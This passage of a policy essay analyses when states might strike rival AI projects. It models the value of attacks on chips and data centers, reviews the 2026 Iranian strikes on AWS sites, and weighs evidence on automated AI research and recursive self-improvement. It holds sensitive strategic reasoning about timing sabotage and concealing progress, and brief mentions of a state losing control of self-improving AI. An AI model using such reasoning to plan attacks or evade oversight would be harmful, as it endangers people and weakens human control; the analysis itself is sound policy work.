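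Copying the finished weights still sharply and suddenly reduces how long an attack could delay that particular AI system. But the model of strikes concerns projects that haven't reached their target yet, and for them the possible delay shrinks a little with each delivery of chips and each improvement in methods. A very large delivery could make it shrink faster for a few weeks. That delivery would be a point of no return only if it supplied most of the computing power the project still lacked and the rival knew this.

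### Where the model could be wrong

In the model, the defender spends whatever it takes to keep building on the original schedule while a foreign power bombs its data centers. Few countries would manage this in practice, and the defender would also need workers, power equipment and air defenses for other purposes. If its effort falters, the real delay is longer than the modeled one.

Private investors might also leave. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) financial model of data centers found that the time until a site has power affects returns more than energy prices or taxes do. In the model, a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, the same delay would cost a 1 GW site more than $5 billion, not counting the destroyed chips. Investors who expected attacks would demand higher returns or build elsewhere, which would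 also lengthen the actual delay. A government could replace their money, and it might want to, since an attack would be strong evidence that a rival considered the sites important, but organizing the spending would take time.

The forecast of computing power also assumes that rapid growth continues. The country can replace destroyed chips so quickly only because it is about to receive so many new ones. If a shortage of electricity or money slowed construction, recovering from a strike would take longer. In the simple calculation, if computing power grows by 25 percent a year instead of doubling, while methods still double in efficiency, destroying 90 percent of the chips two years before the target causes a delay of about nine months instead of two.

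The software feedback loop, in which better AI systems speed up the research that improves them, is harder to judge because the model could be wrong in either direction. Destroying chips would slow progress more than the model predicts if better methods depend mainly on large experiments, and less if AI systems can find those methods using only a few surviving chips. The author's claim that states can't hold off superintelligence indefinitely depends on a strong loop. If the loop is weak, each further advance would depend more on new chips, and an attacker that kept destroying them might hold a project back for much longer than three years.

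The model also assumes that the attack works, which makes the modeled delay too long. Its curves start from a percentage of computing power destroyed, regardless of how many sites the attacker has to hit. The author expects a serious attempt to involve several dozen targets, and considers a Chinese strike on the United States almost infeasible because China would have more sites to destroy and less ability to reach them. Against a country that could shoot back, an attacker might destroy 40 percent of the chips after planning to destroy 90 percent. The maximal strike would be even harder, because the attacker would have to destroy 90 percent of new computing power every month while the defender disperses and protects it.

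Lastly, the model covers only attacks on computing power. An attacker could also damage power supplies, steal research, or interfere with a training run. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes strikes on both energy infrastructure and chips. Adding such attacks would lengthen the delay, perhaps by a lot if new power equipment took years to arrive. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to try first. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that security at leading projects will improve, possibly until covert sabotage is no longer feasible.

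The assumptions about money and construction favor the defender, while those about military success favor the attacker. These errors do not fully cancel, so three years is not a firm upper limit. The finding that early attacks on chip supply achieve more than late ones is more reliable, because it depends on how many chips the country still needs rather than on the exact rate of progress.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

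In the only real case so far, which was much smaller, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the few companies that run computing services on the largest scale). Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure.

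AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers and meant to fail independently of the others. The strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline. They damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from fire suppression did further damage in some places, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

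Amazon's early estimates of the outage were far too short. After the first fire, it expected restoration to take at least a day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. By 3 March it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April, disruption to a second zone took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline.

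On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. AWS promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027 but gave no date for reopening, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

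D in the formula is the delay to the project, which can be much shorter than the time needed to repair a building. The outage lasted more than six months, but it affected ordinary cloud sites, and Kahn (2026) lists banking and payments among the services that failed. AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move to other regions after the first strike, and most did so before the April disruption. A customer that moved in time might have lost only days.

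A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's software, which can run on a few servers in another country. A developer that loses 100,000 linked GPUs may find no other cluster of that size available. In this respect, the Amazon case could lead people to underestimate how effective an attack on a training project would be.

But the length of the outage could overstate the delay, because Amazon had sites elsewhere and little reason to hurry expensive equipment back into a war zone. A government that thought its survival depended on an AI project would probably repair the damage faster or move the surviving chips somewhere safer. Iran used a few drones against a few buildings, whereas the modeled attacks destroy most of a country's computing power, so the outage doesn't show how long a country would need to recover from such an attack.

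The strikes do show the risk of keeping backups close together. AWS designs its services to survive the loss of one zone, but the damage in Bahrain covered several, which was more than the services could withstand. Customers who had kept all their data in that region lost it permanently. An AI developer could lose its checkpoints the same way if it stored them only in two buildings a few miles apart.

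Investors' reactions are another partial test of the model. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). The attacks did not end the company's interest in data centers, but most of that money was for places that were not being bombed. The UAE is a better test. Iran also threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center there but did not carry out the threat, according to Help Net Security. The UAE has since been revising its plans for a major AI data center project and is considering dispersed sites, underground construction and blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel.

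Those changes would probably slow construction and raise its cost, so a country that made them after a first strike would lose more time than the model assumes. They would also make later strikes harder and less effective.

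## Could the real threshold be AI that automates AI research?

In the model of strikes on hardware, AI systems already help to find better training methods. If they could do that work without people, progress might become so fast that a rival would have only weeks to act. Automating this work could matter more to the balance of power between states than a new data center or a finished training run. But developers are approaching this step gradually and do most of the measuring themselves. Even the people with the best access are unsure how far developers have come.

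### The feedback loop

The argument begins with a model that can do the work of AI researchers: propose ideas, write code, run experiments and judge the results. Many copies of it find better training methods. The developer uses these to train a better model, which does research even faster. A developer that builds such a model slightly before its rivals therefore widens its lead. By the time the rivals are alarmed enough to attack, the system they fear may already exist, or AI may have helped its owner build defenses.

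Hendrycks and colleagues treat this loop as the main danger sign. They call it an "intelligence recursion" and reserve the term for AI research with no people involved, unlike the AI-assisted research that developers do now. In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed and the developer makes 10,000 copies of it, which multiplies out to a million researchers, but they assume an overall speed-up of only tenfold. Even if the gains stopped short of superintelligence, they think the leading state might keep its technological advantage for years. They also think a state running the loop at full speed would probably lose control of it.

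When AI research speeds up, a small lead can grow in capability while staying the same in time. If developer B follows the same path as developer A six months later, it stays six months behind. But at ten times the ordinary pace, those six months contain five years' worth of progress, so the gap between their systems becomes ten times as large. A has to use that advantage within six months, for example by disabling B's project, or B will have the system A has now.

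Speed also affects how long an attack remains useful. Suppose that W months of work remain at the ordinary pace and that AI multiplies the pace by v, so the project will finish in W/v months. A strike destroys the chips that run the AI researchers but leaves people enough to carry on at the ordinary pace. Then:

delay = W − W/v

The table uses W = 12. It uses q = 0.6, h = 1 and C = 5 for the value of attack, as in the reactor example.

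| Speed-up from AI | Time to finish without an attack | Delay if attacked now | Delay if attacked a month later | A now | A a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| 4 times | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 10.8 months | 1.8 months | 1.5 | −3.9 |

At first, automated research makes a data center a better target, because a strike now removes most of the researchers along with the chips. But if AI speeds up research tenfold, each month the attacker waits shortens the delay a strike would cause by nine months, and a strike that takes a month to prepare comes too late. If the speed-up is only twofold, each month of waiting shortens the delay by one month, and the opportunity fades as slowly as in the chip factory example. All these delays would be shorter if the owner had enough chips left after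 the strike to restart its AI researchers.

AI-built defenses would probably not arrive all at once either. A model that can find unknown flaws in other people's systems can also help its owner fix its own, so covert sabotage and cyberattacks might stop working early. But a rival with a similar model could also search for flaws faster, so these software defenses might still fail. Missiles are harder to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. A new defense would need factories and field tests, which faster research can't speed up as much.

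### What developers report

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, so recursion had not begun by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

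Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 task types, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, so Anthropic relied on its own product to evaluate that product. A share of the work also doesn't measure how much each part contributes to better models.

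The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the success rate of agents working alone rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents without help therefore still fail at about two thirds of the longer tasks, and human direction probably accounts for much of what the "intern" achieves. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

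OpenAI also scores its models on an RSI Index, named for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version then makes further improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent in July, against 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). The test covers work such as repairing research systems and running experiments, but OpenAI has not published all the tasks or how it weights them. A high score means that a model is useful for research, but doesn't establish that this research leads to a better model that makes further improvements.

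Google fits the same pattern. AI writes more than 75 percent of its production code, but only 11.9 percent of proposed code changes involve very little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026). People across the industry also still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Technical primer* on 30 November.

### Has research become faster?

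A rival would care more about how fast the models improve than about how much of the work AI does. Estimates of how much AI speeds up this progress rose quickly in 2026. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, the system card (safety document) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

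The most thorough outside assessment came in November from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In passages that thezvi quotes, they estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They are confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

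By those figures, AI has not quite doubled the pace of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR's range does include a doubling due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Lorica also reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A value of 1.1 would mean almost nothing has changed, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic is making nearly three years of progress in one year. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to improve on than open-ended research.

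Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

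Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such self-reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research. METR's later estimate of a doubling while people still controlled the work suggests that the warning was right.

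Published research supports a more cautious view. Wen (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found systems that retain useful changes they make to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but no proof of reliably accelerating self-improvement. One of the stronger examples is AIDE², which ran for eight days without supervision and found seven successive improvements to itself. These also helped on tasks it had not seen before, but nobody has shown that the improved version was better at making the next improvement, according to 虎嗅网. Wen's conclusion applies to published studies, and the leading developers may have stronger unpublished results.

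One of the best-known measures of progress is also reaching its limit. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. Above that level, the measure might not distinguish a sudden jump from a small improvement.

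### Applying the four tests

Automated research has no date comparable to a reactor's start-up. Between February and August, the share of work that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will reach 90 percent in late 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technologies often does, the same two months' figures imply that it will reach 90 percent in February 2027. Neither projection covers AL5, where the share was still zero. A government would also have to decide whether to set the threshold at 50, 90 or 100 percent.

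Outsiders see even less of this change than of a training run. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and Anthropic finished training three of those between July and October. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in January that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

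Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. This could help other governments if the evaluators are allowed to publish their findings. Espionage would help less here than it does with a training run, because a spy who obtained METR's unredacted report would have the evidence missing from the public version, but also METR's doubts about how to interpret it.

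How sharply the value of attack falls depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. At the roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimates, it falls slowly, and a single month would be decisive only at a speed-up of about tenfold. The candidate threshold therefore doesn't pass this test now, but it could in a few years.

The loop is also partly reversible. A developer can slow it by giving its AI researchers fewer chips, and Anthropic expects its automation figures to change if developers coordinate a slowdown. But the developer would keep the better methods that automated research had found, so it would keep much of its lead.

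### A sudden advance in methods

One discovery could provide the sharp change that gradual automation lacks. Suppose a new method lets a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. In the simple calculation used for strikes on hardware, effective compute quadruples every year, so a tenfold gain is worth

log(10) / log(4) ≈ 1.66 years

or about 20 months of progress. A project two years from its target would suddenly be four months from it. The 18-month mark, after which an attack on the chip factories buys less and less time, would have passed on the same day. A rival counting chips and buildings would notice nothing.

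Even the developer might not be sure at first, because a method that works in a small experiment can fail in a large one. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights without ordinary training. The best edit raised its accuracy on new math problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and no independent team is known to have repeated the result. This evidence is too weak for a government to sensibly treat it as a turning point. But each session needed only one graphics chip and a few hours. If a future version of the method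 did transform frontier AI, it could first succeed on equipment far too small for outsiders to notice.

Such an advance would also weaken deterrence by sabotage, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes as stable only while countries can monitor and disrupt each other's projects. Monitoring and disruption would both be harder if frontier training no longer took many thousands of chips.

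The advantage might not last, however, because an idea is far easier to steal than a set of weights. If rivals learned of the method within weeks, they would be catching up at about the time they realized they were behind.

### Evidence for a sharp or a gradual transition

Even if AI takes over research at a steady rate, the pace of progress could jump near the end. Let a be the share of research that AI does and s the factor by which it does that share faster. People do the rest at the old speed, so

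overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

With s = 100, the speed of the AI researcher in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, this gives:

| Share of research done by AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 75% | 3.9 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace, while automating the last tenth raises it from 9 times the original pace to 100 times. These figures follow from Amdahl's law. Human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The law could also explain how employees can feel 12 times as productive while progress only doubles. That would happen if AI made about 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. Thomas Kwa of METR has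 modeled how Anthropic's increased code output relates to the speed of its research, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The last tenth may never disappear, because some of it is time spent running experiments. An experiment can occupy thousands of chips for days, whether a human or an AI designs it. If waiting for experiments takes up 10 percent of research time and nothing shortens the wait, research can't speed up more than tenfold, even with unlimited AI researchers.

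A gradual transition would become more likely if the share of work led by AI kept rising while progress stayed at about twice its old pace, if agents remained good at monitoring training runs but poor at harder work, or if developers began to complain mainly about a lack of chips for experiments. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its researchers changed their view of the bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and they are not confident in their current one.

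For a sharp transition, the strongest evidence would be improvements that arrive faster and faster without faster growth in computing power. Suppose that the efficiency of training methods first doubles in 12 months, and that each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

12 × (1 − f^n) / (1 − f) months

If f is 0.8, the first five doublings take 40 months, and all the later ones together would take another 20. Some physical limit would stop the process before then, but a rival would first see a few years of ordinary progress and then an enormous amount within months. If f is 1.1, the first five doublings take 73 months and progress keeps slowing. The two cases look alike early on. The first two doublings take 21.6 months if f is 0.8 and 25.2 months if f is 1.1, and that 3.6-month difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

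A more direct test would be to give an older model and its successor the same number of chips and have each try to improve a third model. If the successor consistently achieved more, and the next model after it did better still, the loop would be self-reinforcing. A developer could run this test on its own models at any time, but a foreign government would have to steal the models first.

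## What happens if governments treat one of these steps as a deadline?

If a government expects a step in a rival's AI project to end its chance of stopping the project, it has a reason to attack before that step, even on weak evidence. It may attack even if it is wrong about what the step would do. The builder would also react to a known deadline, and several of its likely reactions would make an attack more tempting or the project harder to judge.

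### Attacking on weak evidence

Suppose a government puts q, the probability that a rival's project is the dangerous one, at 0.3, and thinks an attack today would delay the project by 24 months. With h = 1 and C = 5, the value of attack, A, is 0.3 × 24 × 1 − 5 = 2.2. The government could also wait six months for better intelligence. If the new evidence raises q to 0.6 while the delay an attack would cause falls to 12 months, A is still 2.2. An attack then would be worth as much as one today, so the government faces no deadline.

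But if the rival takes a step during those six months that cuts the delay to three months, A falls to −3.2. The government would then be twice as confident that the project was dangerous, but attacking it would no longer be worthwhile. If the government expects this, it may attack now, even though it thinks the project is probably not dangerous.

The new evidence might also clear the rival. Suppose it is equally likely to raise q to 0.6 or lower it to zero. If q falls to zero, the government leaves the project alone. Waiting is therefore worth half of what A would be if q rose to 0.6, or nothing if A would be negative by then.

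| Delay still possible after waiting | A if the evidence is incriminating | Expected value of waiting | A if the government attacks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 18 months | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | −3.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, waiting is better as long as a later attack would still cause about 16 months of delay. If a later attack would cause only 12 months of delay, the government loses something by waiting, though it has no particular date by which it must decide. If a later attack would cause only three months, the government loses the whole option by waiting. If it attacks now to avoid that, it has a 70 percent chance of hitting the wrong project.

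An imaginary deadline can do as much harm as a real one. A government that thinks it is in the bottom row when it is in the top one will attack for a gain of 2.2 when waiting would have been worth 4.7. In a chapter centered on this kind of belief, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters more for stability than how fast the technology advances. The chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that the research organization RAND published with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Israel's fear of fallout from Osirak is an earlier example, since the fallout would probably have been slight.

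The builder can also come under pressure. In AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, so each concludes that it must attack first. Suppose waiting carries a 20 percent chance that the other side strikes first, causing a loss of 20. This lowers the value of waiting by 4. Even in the top row, where no step closes the window, waiting is then worth only 0.7 and attacking looks better. The calculation assumes that attacking first removes the danger, which is doubtful if the other side has nuclear weapons.

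### How a builder would respond

Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack into three groups, each of which mainly changes a different term of the formula. Protecting the project lowers D, threatening to retaliate raises C, and reassuring the rival lowers h, because the rival then expects less harm if the project succeeds. A builder can't fully pursue all three, because reassuring its rivals would require leaving the project open to attack, which conflicts with protecting it.

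If a rival announces a deadline, however, the builder's quickest response is to get past it. Suppose a government says that it will attack before a developer copies a finished model's weights to a second site. The developer can start the transfer as soon as the training run ends and, in the earlier example, finish it in 28 minutes. If the government needs a month to prepare a strike, its threat would only encourage the developer to hurry. A deadline would also give developers another reason to skip tests. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the RAND volume, argues that competition already leads them to cut corners on safety.

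The builder could also hide its progress. Arnold expects secrecy, counterespionage and perhaps false information that makes a project look less advanced than it is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe without endorsing an alternative American strategy that also involves concealment. The United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect them, and make it hard for rivals to judge where and how to strike. But once rivals know that builders hide their progress, they have much less reason to trust reassuring evidence, so a developer with a harmless project would find it harder to prove that it was harmless.

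Hardening a site takes longer and is easier to see, so it can create the deadline it was meant to remove. Suppose a builder starts moving its chips underground, where an attack would delay it by six months instead of 24. With q at 0.3, A will fall from 2.2 to −3.2 when the work is finished, so a rival has a reason to attack during construction. Mueller adds that the builder pays most of the cost in advance, and that a partial defense may achieve little because the attacker can target whatever remains weak.

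Rivals may also read hardening as a sign of guilt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, says that a state which hardens its project and rejects both transparency and negotiation gives others ample confirmation of its intentions. This inference is risky because a builder may harden its project out of fear of thieves, or because another government has just threatened to sabotage it.

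Better cybersecurity could make missile strikes more likely. If covert sabotage stops working, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests it might, a rival would have to choose between an open strike and no attack. For the same reason, Oscar Delaney of IAPS says that people who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race for superintelligence might want developers not to adopt the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and are less likely to turn to physical attacks. But security weak enough to let in foreign saboteurs would also let in thieves.

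Dispersing the chips avoids some of these problems, since no single construction site attracts attention, but inspectors would later have more places to check.

The last response is to advance in steps too small to provoke anyone, which Delaney calls salami-slicing. The United States could enlarge its computing capacity and its training runs so gradually that China never sees a clear moment to intervene. With q at 0.6 and a possible delay of 24 months, A is 9.4. If each step removes one month of delay, it lowers A by only 0.6, which is too little to justify a war. After 16 such steps, A is −0.2 and the opportunity to intervene has gone.

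### Can a threat work without a clear line?

Salami-slicing is possible because, in Delaney's view, AI development has no definitive point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage. A nuclear strike is a single, unmistakable event, whereas even the start of AI self-improvement, the usual candidate for a red line, is gradual and hard to pinpoint.

Delaney also gives two reasons why this may not matter much. First, an unclear line can still deter. NATO countries have never said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew nobody would respond. Second, a state can reveal its line by escalating gradually. If China began with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, the United States would learn what China objected to while both still had time to negotiate.

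Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that fully automated AI research already gives MAIM a usable red line. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws also influence behavior despite using imprecise terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and that a threat to sabotage "AGI", for example, would be useless.

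The proposed red line would be hard to enforce because a developer could avoid crossing it by keeping a few people to approve what its AI systems do. In the earlier calculation based on Amdahl's law, research ran 50 times as fast once AI did 99 percent of it, so most of the danger could arrive before any developer fully automated its research and crossed the line.

Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same nuclear threat, from the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason why China might not dare to launch a cyberattack on an American AI project. A vague threat can deter, but this one may deter the saboteur that MAIM relies on.

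A red line is useful only if the other side can still respond after someone crosses it, and after a point of no return it can't. If a government made the copying of weights its red line, it could enforce that line only by attacking before the developer copied them, so the red line would become a deadline for the attack.

David Abecassis, another critic, raises a version of this problem, arguing that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the process at months to years, and that better transparency would let states agree on earlier lines with wider margins. If AI sped up research tenfold, as in an earlier example, a strike that took a month to prepare would come too late, so their argument depends on those earlier lines more than their first answer suggests.

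Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument. He starts with a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives another 60 percent to the United States backing down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives

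0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about a 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgments, and small changes matter. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. He treats the premises as largely independent but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the second depends partly on the third.

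### False alarms and the comparison with nuclear deterrence

Even a government with a clear line has to know whether a rival has crossed it. Arnold thinks this is harder than the MAIM proposal suggests. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was rushing toward superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a new model design, and the United States would fail to respond to a real threat. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because it relied so heavily on better algorithms, which are harder to observe than buildings.

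False alarms could be common. Suppose a rival has ten large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. An intelligence service correctly flags a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 20 percent of the time. On average, it will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.8 harmless ones, so a flagged project has a one in three chance of being dangerous. With a delay of 24 months, A is 3, and attacking a flagged project is still the better choice under the formula, even though the project is probably harmless.

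Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They think rational states can't avoid escalation without cooperation. They present MAIM as a way to reduce that danger through communication, gradual steps and verification.

MAIM's proponents are right that governments would fear one another's projects even without the theory. But the threat of sabotage also gives builders a reason to hide their work, which makes it even harder to monitor. MAIM would therefore have to improve verification faster than it increases secrecy, and Arnold doubts that the tools will exist in time.

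Wildeford and Delaney object to the comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a state can see an attack coming, knows who launched it, and can be almost sure that its own weapons will survive and reach the attacker. An attack on an AI project might fail, the owner might rebuild, and it might be unclear who was responsible. They also note that most governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as outrageous, so a state would have to change that view before its threats to attack became believable.

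Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this applies the wrong test, because MAIM means disabling a project before it succeeds and doesn't depend on surviving a first strike and hitting back. Fear of sabotage can discourage a builder even if they would never learn who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program, and expect governments to view data centers differently once they understand what is at stake.

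This answers the points about retaliation and attribution, but not the one about whether sabotage would succeed. A builder that expects sabotage to fail, or to delay it by only a few weeks, has little reason to stop. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an American attack, while the United States and China both have them.

A further criticism is that giving up a project leaves its owner about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the owner might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might do so. They think the threat would still help, because the state would have to protect the project with money it could have spent on research, and might choose less alarming methods.

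Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the RAND volume, sees the danger in the years before AGI arrives. States don't know then what their rivals can do or what would provoke them, and fear of falling behind can make an early strike look rational. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. She recommends moving through the period quickly and openly, and perhaps using AGI itself to help leaders predict how a crisis might unfold.

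Openness helps a government learn whether to attack before the window closes, but speed leaves it less time to learn and shortens the delay it could still cause by attacking. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can follow published tests, computing capacity and the size of training runs. The heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest that they may not be able to do so in a fast race.

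### Would AI end nuclear deterrence?

Much of the motive for attack depends on whether superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might, but James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it almost certainly would not.

To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The opponent could add decoys, choose routes at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, the opponent could deliver weapons some other way.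 Russia has been developing a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defense.

Fearon uses North Korea to show that superior wealth achieves little against nuclear weapons. Its population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is minuscule, but its nuclear forces protect it from invasion. If nuclear weapons would also protect a country from a rival with superintelligence, losing the race would be much less dangerous. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* similarly argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, because American nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure.

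This argument lowers h in the formula. But the nuclear weapons that would protect a country from domination also make its data centers far more dangerous to attack, which raises C. Suppose a strike has q = 0.6, D = 24 and C = 5. If a nuclear exchange would add 5,000 to C, a 2 percent chance of one adds 100. If h is 10, as it might be for a government that fears for its survival, A is 144 − 105 = 39, and the government might still take the risk. If h is 1, A is 14.4 − 105 = −90.6.

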